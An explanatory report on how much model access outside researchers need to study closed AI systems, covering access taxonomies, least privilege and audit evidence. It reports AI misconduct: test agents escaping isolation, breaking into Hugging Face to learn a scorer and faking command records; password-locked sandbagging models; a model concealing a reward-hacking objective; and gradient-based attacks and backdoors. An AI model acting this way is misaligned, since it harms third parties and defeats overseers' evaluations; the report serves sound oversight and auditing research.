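# Giving AI researchers the least model access their work needs

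## What does minimal sufficient access mean?

Minimal sufficient access is the principle that outside researchers studying a closed AI model should get enough access to answer their study's question and no more. A model is closed if its developer does not publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, and everyone else reaches them through a chat page or an API, a programming interface that takes a prompt and returns a reply.

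One reason to give outsiders any access is independence. External evaluation means developers do not mark their own homework, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) puts it, and developers may also lack the capacity or incentive to do all the research the field needs.

Suppose a university team studies interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. The team suspects that a closed model sometimes gives a false answer even though the true one is present somewhere in its computation. To check, the team asks the developer for the model's activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to a reply) on ten thousand test questions. The ordinary API is not enough because most classical interpretability tools need full access to a model's internals, according to *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), while commercial APIs offer at best the probabilities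 of a few likely next words.

If the developer refuses access, the researchers must either abandon the study or use a small open model and hope their findings carry over. If it agrees, sensitive material goes to people it does not employ, and the model could be leaked or stolen. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a field in which developers restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators lack the information they need. The report came out of a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security institute, with support from Google.

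### What there is to give access to

A language model splits text into tokens, which are often parts of words. For example, "computation" may become "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). The model then processes these tokens layer by layer. Each layer uses weights that stay the same from prompt to prompt to compute new activations. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

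At the end of the computation stand the logits, one raw score for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%; at T = 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. The model draws one token, then repeats the process for the next, and generating a reply this way is called sampling. Someone who sees the logits as well as the reply can work out how likely the other tokens were, such as the second token's roughly one-in-four chance at T = 1.

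Gradients show how a small change in each weight or input would change a chosen measure of the output, such as the probability of a harmful reply. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but a researcher can also compute gradients without changing the weights. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on chosen data, which changes its weights. A researcher doesn't need a copy of the weights to do this, since they can upload examples and have the developer's servers do the training.

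A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one moment in its training. A researcher can use a series of checkpoints to watch an ability develop. Outside testers typically use a checkpoint before a release because the final model does not exist yet. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it gives its final answer. Because this text is output and not an activation, a developer can show or hide it without exposing the model's internals. A helpful-only model is a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers want it because they learn little about what a model can do when it refuses.

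### Black boxes, white boxes and other boxes

Researchers sort model access into categories from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adopts three of them and adds two more, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box". The table follows the paper's definitions, except that limited fine-tuning counts as grey-box here, while the paper places fine-tuning with the white-box techniques.

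| Category | What the researcher can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Send prompts and read outputs | All internals |
| Grey-box access | The same, plus a limited view of internals (logits, some activations) or limited fine-tuning | Weights and most other internals |
| De facto white-box access | Run any analysis on the internals remotely | A copy of the weights |
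| White-box access | Read and change weights, activations and gradients | Knowledge of how the developer made the model |
| Outside-the-box information | Read training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | The model itself, unless another category comes with it |

The third row, de facto white-box access, matters most for what follows. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each category permits, including gradient-guided attacks, fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms. De facto white-box access allows every model-based technique on the list and only prevents researchers from copying the weights.

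Other papers define these access levels differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has server logs, system prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, but no access to the model's internals. The typical case is a company that deploys somebody else's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses helpful-only models under black-box access, which is also reasonable, since one can query such a model without seeing inside it. Hurel and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access. A developer and an evaluator who agree on "grey-box access" may therefore mean different things by it, so a list of specific permissions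 is safer than a label.

### From least privilege to research access

The restrictive half of the idea dates back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under one of these, least privilege, every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The military need-to-know rule is an example. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

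Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The principle also leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. Neither reason assumes that the user is malicious, so both apply even when a respectable laboratory asks a developer for more access than it needs. A companion principle makes "no access" the default and requires reasons for allowing access. The paper presents all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

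Least privilege is easy to apply when the job is known in advance, as a booking clerk's is. Later work on access control often assumes this. For instance, *User Authorization in a System with a Role-Based Access Control* (Belim, Belim and colleagues, 2018) starts with a given list of permissions that a user must have and addresses which of several roles should supply them. An interpretability team can seldom provide such a list, because it may find out which layer of the model matters only after looking at the others.

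In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers arrange controlled, arm's-length interactions with their AI systems instead of releasing the systems openly. The arrangement has to prevent users from causing harm with the system, deliberately or not, and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. An ordinary commercial API does roughly this. Research is harder to accommodate because many studies consist of modifying a model, for example by fine-tuning it or switching off parts of it. A developer can still permit such changes on its own machines, provided that the altered model stays there and other users never receive it.

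In October 2023 Bucknall and Trager put the two strands together and gave the result its name. They proposed "minimal sufficient access" for researchers and auditors, delivered through structured access such as a specialised API, and asked what it would consist of. Their answer began with a catalogue of permissions in five groups:

- sampling from the model
- fine-tuning it
- inspecting its internals
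- modifying its internals
- "meta" access, meaning checkpoints, training data, related models of other sizes, and facts about how the developer built the model.

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers, and found that the access required varies greatly between research areas. Their discussion of security is more relevant to the principle of minimal access. They would reserve sensitive access for more trusted researchers, but give everyone, however trusted, only the minimum their proposed research needs. A researcher with an excellent record and a strict confidentiality agreement would still not get gradients for a study that does not use them.

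### A floor and a ceiling

Minimal sufficient access is enough access for a study to do its work, and no more. Most policy documents emphasize either the lower limit or the upper one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and AEF-1, a standard for such evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access". Both set lower limits, but Charnock and colleagues complain that neither document specifies when a given form of access is necessary. Upper limits come from work on security. Hurel and colleagues base their controls on least privilege, need-to-know and time limits, and NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from a US government agency, argues for vetting researchers and for monitoring and limiting their access.

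Minimal sufficient access needs both a ceiling and a floor on access. With only a ceiling, a developer could comply by granting no access, and with only a floor, an evaluator could request the weights, training data and source code every time, since these would usually be enough.

Bucknall and Trager give no formula. The one below is this report's own shorthand, which keeps the two limits separate.

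Choose the permission set A with the lowest risk R(A), subject to C(q, A) ≥ c.

Here q is the study's question, C(q, A) is how confidently a researcher with permissions A can answer it, and c is the confidence required. R(A) is the expected harm from granting A to these people under these safeguards. Access is sufficient if C(q, A) ≥ c, and minimal if no other sufficient set of permissions has a lower R(A). Neither R nor C has an agreed unit, so the formula can help rank options but cannot produce a numerical answer.

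The access a study needs depends on how confident its conclusion must be, even when the topic stays the same. One success is enough to show that a model can write a working cyberattack, so sampling its outputs will do. A hundred failures prove much less about whether the model lacks the ability, since a better prompt or a little fine-tuning might have brought it out, so showing that it can't write one requires a larger A.

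The formula also does not require the developer to grant the set it picks out, since even the least risky sufficient set may be too dangerous. In that case the developer can add safeguards, which lower R for the same permissions, or the researchers can settle for a narrower question.

Two permissions that look harmless separately may reveal something together, so the risk of a set of permissions is not just the sum of their individual risks. Saltzer and Schroeder noted this problem in databases, where a person allowed to see only statistical summaries can sometimes work out individual entries from them.

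### Why permissions do not form one ladder

People often picture access as a single scale, but individual permissions do not nest neatly, mainly because seeing something and changing it are separate permissions. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a gradient of access and studies how risk changes along it. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes black-, grey- and white-box access cumulative, so that each includes the one before. A single scale works for ready-made bundles of permissions because whoever defines the bundles can nest them.

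Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished permission to read from permission to write, and observed that an intruder can alter information without seeing it. Reading and writing can also be separated inside a language model. In an ablation, a researcher switches off a component by setting its activations to zero, or to their average, and watches how the replies change. Bucknall and Trager point out that this can work without knowing the original values.

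By contrast, a researcher can train a probe without seeing the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from those activations, such as whether a statement is true. If the training happens on the developer's servers, the researcher can supply the labelled examples and get back only an accuracy score. This also has a precedent from 1975, in which a file's owner lets others learn the average of the data without seeing the data itself.

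The interpretability team could do its study in at least two ways. It could sample from the model, download activations from the relevant layers and train probes on its own computers. Or it could sample from the model and send its labels and probe code to the developer, who runs the code and returns the scores. Both routes can show whether the truth is readable from the activations while the model answers falsely. Both sets of permissions are minimal, because removing any permission from either would make the study fail, yet neither set contains the other. Choosing between them therefore requires comparing their risks. The second looks safer because the raw activations stay with the developer, but the developer has to run outsiders' code on systems that hold the weights.

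Two of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much that second route hides. One thought researchers could map where information sits in a model without learning the actual numbers. The other replied that any such interface would still reveal how many components the model has and how large they are.

If the team changes its question, the access it needs changes too. A probe can show that the activations contain information about the truth, but not that the model's replies depend on that information. To show that, the team would need to modify activations, for example by ablation, which neither of the two sets allows.

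Levels of access do not form a strict ranking, even at the top. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds that published weights are enough for many interpretability questions but not for all. Questions about how training data shaped a behaviour often need some combination of the data, checkpoints and gradients from training. A researcher with the training data and a plain API can check whether a test question was in the data, while a researcher with the weights but not the data may be unable to.

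A study needs more than permissions. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model and time for the work as separate from access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) looks for an "exchange rate" between access, data and computing power, so that an auditor who can't get access to the internals might negotiate for more data or compute instead. That trade could work for a team measuring how often a model misbehaves, but probably not for the interpretability team, because the model's replies don't contain activations, however many the team collects.

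## How much access does each kind of research need?

Bucknall and Trager's five groups of permissions break down into 19 forms of access. Permissions can't all be ranked on one scale, so a developer who wants to grant the minimum has to choose from a list like this one. The list applies to transformers, the design behind today's large language models, and only partly to other systems.

| Group | Form of access | What the researcher can do |
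|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Basic sampling | Send prompts automatically and read the replies |
| | Logits and probabilities | See how likely each candidate token was |
| | Sampling algorithms | Change how the system picks the next token, for example through the temperature |
| Fine-tuning | Supervised | Train the model on examples |
| | Custom loss | Train it towards a goal the researcher defines, or hold parts of it fixed |
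| | Reinforcement learning | Train it by rewarding some replies over others |
| Inspecting | Parameters | Read the weights |
| | Activations and attention | Read the intermediate values for an input, including how much each token draws on the others |
| | Gradients | Read the gradients of a chosen measure without changing the weights |
| | Embeddings and residual stream | Read the numbers that represent each token and the information that passes between layers |
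| | Custom functions | Run calculations on any of these, such as a probe |
| Modifying | Parameters | Change the weights directly |
| | Activations and attention | Change these values while the model processes an input |
| | Embeddings and residual stream | The same, for these values |
| | Custom functions | Run calculations that alter the internals partway through |
| Meta | Training data | Read or search the data, or learn facts about it |
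| | Training snapshots | Use checkpoints |
| | Model families | Compare related models that differ in one respect, such as size |
| | Model information | Learn the architecture, size or training procedure |

Many of these forms come in degrees. Access to training data could mean a full copy, a few summary facts, or a limited number of queries to check whether a text is in the data. In August 2023, OpenAI's commercial API offered five of the 19 forms, Anthropic's offered three, and Google's offered two. No company offered the other 14. Even OpenAI's "logits and probabilities" covered only the five most likely next tokens.

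### The 2023 survey

To see which forms of model access researchers rely on, Bucknall and Trager collected safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020, along with papers that cited them. They did this in the first week of April 2023. They excluded surveys, opinion pieces, work on reinforcement-learning systems and papers that were too vague about their models. That left 66 papers, 30 from the first search and 36 from the citations.

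| Research area | Own organisation's model | API only | Open model | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Fifty-four of the papers used an in-house model or an open one, both of which give complete access to the internals. Only six relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations. Company researchers used in-house models in 26 of their 37 papers. Academics did so in one of their 18, and mostly made do with open models (10 papers) or an API (5).

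These counts show what access researchers used, which may not be what they needed. Someone who already has the weights has no reason to use less access, so the counts can overstate need. They can also understate it, because a project that a team drops for lack of access produces no paper to count. The sample is also small, especially for robustness, and it starts from company research.

Some of the missing projects came up in the 12 interviews. Six interviewees worked on alignment, four on evaluations, two on interpretability and none on robustness. Seven, all employed mainly in academia, said that access could decide whether a project went ahead. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and could not do the project without a practical way to fine-tune.

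Seven interviewees also mentioned abilities that appear only in large models. One gave the example of variable binding, in which a user says that X stands for sunflowers and then keeps talking about X. GPT-4 handled this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so the interviewee doubted that their mechanisms were worth studying, even with full access.

### Evaluations

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. In 2023, evaluations mostly required basic sampling, preferably with fine-tuning, because some abilities appear only after fine-tuning. The sampling has to be automated and cheap, since statistically significant results require many replies. The model also has to stay the same throughout. One interviewee complained that an API model changed without notice halfway through an analysis.

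Some standard measurements need token probabilities too. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text of N tokens, is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(i))

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. Replies alone don't contain these probabilities, and estimating them by asking for the same token over and over is slow and inexact.

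Explaining a result takes more access than measuring it. Bucknall and Trager cite the pseudonymous writer janus, who in 2022 attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's judgements of its replies. Credible sources later told janus that the developer had not trained the model with RLHF. One line of documentation about the training method would have prevented the mistake. An evaluator may also need to search the training data, because a model that has seen the test questions can score well from memory.

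Evaluators now want some things that the 2023 list barely covers or omits. For instance, the list has no separate entry for a hidden chain of thought, although a developer can withhold it while returning the reply. The transcript format in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) allows reasoning to be included in full, summarized or redacted. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model suspected a test may need the full version, since a summary could easily omit the one relevant sentence.

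METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, considers access to hidden chains of thought as sensitive as access to non-public models or to models without production safeguards. In the 2023 taxonomy, a helpful-only model would count as part of a model family, since it differs from the released model only in its fine-tuning. A developer has to separately lift any filters that run outside the model and block certain prompts or replies.

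Checkpoints were on the 2023 list, and *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) shows a use for them. It examines how a model's ability to act as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools, develops during pretraining. The researchers ran the same software-engineering benchmark on nine checkpoints from five stages of training. They recorded every run, so they could break down a rise in the score into changes in particular behaviours. The final model alone would have shown only the end point. They had the checkpoints because they trained the model themselves, but an outside team would need a developer to save and serve them.

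A 2023 interviewee said researchers could still learn plenty from a model's inputs and outputs alone. That is probably still true for many evaluations. But *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that, for high-stakes questions, access to internals, source code, training data and internal test results will matter more as black-box analysis reaches its limits.

### Alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make a model behave more as its users want, for example by making it more honest or less toxic. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers in the survey involved fine-tuning a model, because the typical experiment is to train a model differently and see what changes.

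Supervised fine-tuning covers only part of this work. A researcher might want to train a model to minimise

L = L(examples) + λ · L(penalty)

The first term measures how far the model's replies are from a set of example replies. The second penalises an unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts. Researchers can't run this experiment on a service that accepts examples but not a custom loss function.

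An interviewee described a similar gap. Their team wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, but OpenAI's API offered only supervised fine-tuning. The team also didn't know how the service changed the model. They suspected that it trained only a small part of the model, so in one project they used that method on a second model to keep the two roughly comparable. If they guessed wrong, the comparison was wrong too. Providers can share details of the fine-tuning method at little risk, because those details describe the service and reveal little about the underlying model.

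Researchers studying generalisation, meaning how training on one thing changes behaviour elsewhere, also need information about the data. Suppose a model becomes more reluctant to be shut down after RLHF. Another interviewee pointed out this is much more worrying if nothing in the training data encouraged it. Researchers can detect the reluctance by sampling from the model, but they can't tell whether the data encouraged it. They might be able to tell by searching the fine-tuning data, which they wouldn't need to download.

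More recent work also treats fine-tuning as something to test. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists comparisons in which an evaluator measures a model's fairness, robustness and compliance before and after fine-tuning it. The evaluator needs both versions of the model, because without the earlier one it is hard to say whether the fine-tuning caused a fault or the fault was already there.

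Some alignment research can't be done through an API. Studying pretraining methods requires pretraining models, which access to a finished model doesn't allow. Other projects need people to label data or several models that train and evaluate each other, and a research API doesn't provide either.

### Interpretability

Of the four areas, interpretability needs the deepest access. Bucknall and Trager list reading and modifying weights and activations as key requirements for many of its methods. One interviewee said that for now the field needs everything, including full access to the code.

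Path patching requires a researcher to read and change a model's activations, which sampling doesn't allow. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, copies one component's activations, and pastes them into a run on another prompt. For example, suppose a model places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the Colosseum in Rome. If pasting a component's activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that component probably carries information about the city.

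Like ablation, causal tracing and weight editing don't require researchers to see the numbers along the way. The two interviewees who disagreed about how much an interface could hide were partly thinking of different secrets. The optimist's example was causal tracing, which locates information in the model and needn't show any values. The pessimist edited weights to change a model's answers and had never needed to read them, but worried about revealing the architecture. An interface for editing could accept the question, the current answer, the desired answer and an algorithm to run, though even this would partly reveal the architecture.

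If a developer only wants to protect the values of a model's weights, researchers can do some interpretability work through an interface, but much less if the architecture is also secret. Some experiments may be impossible without exposing the weights. One interviewee wanted to test how weights store memories by passing gradients through a layer, and thought some of that work would amount to seeing the parameters.

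Bucknall and Trager left access to internals out of the research API they recommended, because internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. At the time, most interpretability research used toy models, some with a single layer, and one interviewee doubted that any technique was computationally feasible on the largest models. That doubt now looks mistaken. Tlaie and Farrell point to sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations as a set of features, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. Researchers have scaled these up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

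Tlaie and Farrell also sort methods by the access they need. They think an evaluator with access to a single layer could use several, including sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which a researcher adds to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Tracing whole circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task, takes more access. How much more is unclear, because the paper labels circuit methods grey-box in a heading and white-box in a diagram caption. These labels are less useful to a developer than knowing which layers a study needs and whether it reads or changes activations.

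### Robustness

Robustness research studies how well a model performs under attack or on unfamiliar inputs. The 2023 evidence is thinnest here, with seven papers and no interviews. Bucknall and Trager concluded from those papers that this research depends heavily on fine-tuning and gradients, and elsewhere they single out logits as particularly important.

A researcher attacking a model by hand tries a prompt, reads the reply and guesses what to change. Gradients let the researcher calculate which changes are most likely to produce a harmful reply, try those first, and repeat. The researcher also needs fine-tuning access to train the model on its failures before checking whether it still fails.

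Some robustness tests need much less access. Tlaie and Farrell class red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards) and tests on data from unfamiliar domains as black-box work. They place systematically generating adversarial inputs at a darker shade of grey-box access, and using gradients to find backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) at a lighter one. By contrast, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that adversarial attacks are challenging without access to the weights.

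Finding a weakness in a model can require less access than arguing that it has none. One successful jailbreak is enough to show a weakness, whatever access the tester had. To argue that a model has no weaknesses, the tester should have tried the strongest attacks available, which may use gradients.

### Incident investigations

The 2023 survey has no category for incident investigations, which establish what an AI agent did when something went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) names three kinds of information that investigators need: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. The developer or the company that deployed the agent holds much of this. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that the records should let an investigator distinguish a tool malfunction from three errors by the agent: choosing the wrong tool, giving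 it the wrong arguments, or using tools in the wrong order. The agent's final message may look the same in all four cases.

One such investigation followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked on site at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and they spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers.

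They could use this to reconstruct who did what and why. They concluded, for example, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. With only a log of commands, they would have seen the break-in but might have had to guess the motive.

The investigation also shows why a sample of transcripts can be too little. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so agents that attacked were overrepresented. It later added a larger set, based on which agents had used the message board. To check how complete the collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that each came from. They estimated that they had transcripts for the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check required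 the messages as well as the transcripts, since the transcripts alone could not have shown what was missing.

The transcripts were also not entirely reliable, because in roughly 7% of them agents had faked the record of a command so that it appeared to do something else. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

METR could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. More transcripts of the same kind would probably not settle either question. An investigator would need training records, and probably checkpoints, to study where the behaviour came from, and would have to run the model in new situations to study what else the agents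 would have done.

The investigators also needed a second model to read the transcripts. They used about $400,000 in free credits in six days, mostly had AI agents do the analysis, and found those agents often unreliable. At first, OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with the work, and METR says permission to use the model without them was crucial. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The 2023 taxonomy doesn't list volume or speed separately, but a read-only study of a thousand long transcripts depends on both. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* argues more broadly for this kind of access, because outsiders who get weaker models than a developer's own staff also have less AI labour to put into safety research.

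Other questions are more about the company than the model. For a report on what AI agents inside AI companies can do, METR (2026) drew partly on information from the companies about how they use these agents. No permission on the 2023 list covers access to such information.

### Matching permissions to questions

The unanswered questions in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* included which research methods are possible with access between black-box and white-box. The table below is therefore a starting point for negotiation between researcher and developer. An asterisk marks an entry inferred from how the method works; the other entries are based on the sources above. Every row that involves a model assumes the model's version stays fixed during the study.

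| Research question | Method | Least permissions | What would not suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model misbehave? | Run many test prompts | Automated sampling in volume | A chat page used by hand* |
| Does the model lack a dangerous ability? | Try hard to bring the ability out | Sampling from a helpful-only model, plus fine-tuning* | A model that refuses the task |
| At what size does an ability appear? | Test models of several sizes | Sampling from a model family, with relative sizes | One model of unknown size* |
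| When in training does an ability appear? | Run one test on successive checkpoints | Sampling from checkpoints, with their place in training | The final model |
| How do RLHF and supervised fine-tuning differ in effect? | Train the same model both ways | Both kinds of fine-tuning, sampling, details of the method | Supervised fine-tuning alone |
| Did training data encourage a behaviour directly? | Search the data for examples | Sampling, plus searches of the fine-tuning data* | Sampling alone |
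| Do the activations contain a piece of information? | Train a probe | A probe that runs on the developer's servers and returns scores | Replies or logits* |
| Does the reply depend on that information? | Ablation or path patching | Changing activations during a run, plus sampling | A probe's accuracy score |
| Can someone get past the safeguards at all? | Red-teaming | Sampling | Documentation of the safeguards* |
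| Do the safeguards hold against strong attacks? | Gradient-guided search for failures | Sampling, plus gradients for chosen inputs* | Prompts written by hand* |
| What did agents do in an incident, and why? | Read and cross-check the records | Complete transcripts with tool calls and raw chains of thought, plus a second record to check them against* | Querying the model afterwards* |
| Would the agents have done worse elsewhere? | Run the same model in new situations | Sampling from the model involved, with the same tools* | Transcripts of the incident* |
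| How did training produce the behaviour? | Trace it through training | Training records and checkpoints* | Transcripts of the incident* |

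## What do researchers miss when they get too little access?

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models could mostly just send prompts and read the replies. Casper and colleagues surveyed earlier research, without running experiments of their own, and argued that this was too little access for a rigorous audit. Since then, several teams have planted faults in models and counted how often investigators with different tools find them. The results support some of the argument, but in one large comparison the best tools needed no access to the model's internals.

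### The case against black-box audits

An auditor who can only query a model can try a tiny share of its possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens. If it has a backdoor, it might misbehave only when a prompt contains one odd phrase, and it will pass every test that leaves the phrase out. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box.

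The auditor's choice of prompts affects the result. A developer who knows the test cases can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. A model can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. When a system refuses a request, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the reply.

A language model's explanation of its answer often doesn't match the process that produced the answer, so researchers can't rely on asking the model to explain itself. An auditor can instead change part of the input and watch how the reply changes, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such methods also often fail to identify what caused a decision.

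They then give an example of what internals would add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. The auditor can prompt the model and look for examples of pandering, but finding none proves little. Access to activations would also let the auditor train a probe to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the probe fails, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to act on, which is stronger evidence that it doesn't pander.

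This works in principle, but the reassuring result would probably be rare. If the user has mentioned their politics, a capable model almost certainly represents that fact somewhere. Finding the representation with a probe doesn't show whether the replies depend on it, and failing to find it may just mean the probe is poor.

Casper and colleagues also point out that many black-box attacks are workarounds for missing access. Some attackers use gradients to find a harmful prompt on an open model, then try it on a closed one. Others make many queries to estimate gradients that white-box access would give them directly. But Casper and colleagues concede that some purely black-box attacks are competitive against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective.

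The survey shows that many techniques need access to a model's internals, and that black-box tests can't prove a fault is absent. White-box methods can't yet prove this for a large model either, since thorough analysis has worked only for simple tasks. The survey doesn't show how many more faults an auditor with deeper access would find.

### Tests that alter the model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested part of this argument by asking whether an evaluator who can alter a model learns more about its worst behaviour than one who can only write prompts. They used eight "unlearning" methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to lose knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight versions per method and added one model that another team had published, for a total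 of 65 models.

The researchers attacked each model in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six changing the weights or activations, and measured how much of its original score on a biology test the model regained. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The unlearning method that best combined forgetting with retained general ability lowered the score to 26%, close to guessing. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best attack on the weights or activations raised it to 66%. An evaluator who could only prompt the model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

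On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also supplied private prompt attacks that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning did at least as well as those on 60 of the 65 models.

Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might bring out, but the estimate can be far too high. In the example above, fine-tuning gave 66% and prompting gave 28%. If outsiders can fine-tune the model or obtain its weights, 66% is the relevant figure. If they can only send prompts, 66% may overstate the risk, or there may be a more effective prompt that nobody has found yet.

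When the researchers tried to predict the worst case from prompts more precisely, using attacks that altered the model helped only modestly. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when none of the attacks altered the model and 0.83 when some did. All 65 models came from one small model, and most were successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests.

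### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model performs below its real ability on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of them were: Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tests unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, as false leads.

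In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes on the models' activations. This was more than black-box access, but the team couldn't train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on just one correct answer to a test restored its full performance. The team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. Its confidence that Maple, an honest model, was sandbagging fell from 91% to 49%, just under the 50% threshold for a correct verdict. But the team also wrongly lost confidence that Oak was sandbagging, and ended with only two correct verdicts out of five.

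The blue team didn't have time during the game to train Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, which they think would have convinced the team. So the team needed both permission to train the model and enough time to run the right test.

Even with enough time, the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one example also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 points on a hard science test, so a jump might mean the model was sandbagging or just that it had learned something from the example.

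The probes had correctly pointed to Cedar in the first phase, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. The double negatives had set off false alarms in other models, and the team had no reliable way to correct for them.

The game doesn't isolate the effect of training access. The same people examined the same models in both phases, so by the end they had both more access and more time with the models. The rules let the red team train its models to evade black-box detection but not white-box detection, which favours the white-box methods. Models with a password may also be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

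### Searching for an unknown behaviour

Unlike the blue team, the teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) didn't know what kind of fault to look for. The model they investigated had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in ways the designers didn't intend, and its makers had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective.

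Four teams are too few to isolate the effect of access. Suppose one team had less access than the others and was the only one to fail. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would fall on that team a quarter of the time. The teams may also differ in skill and effort, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

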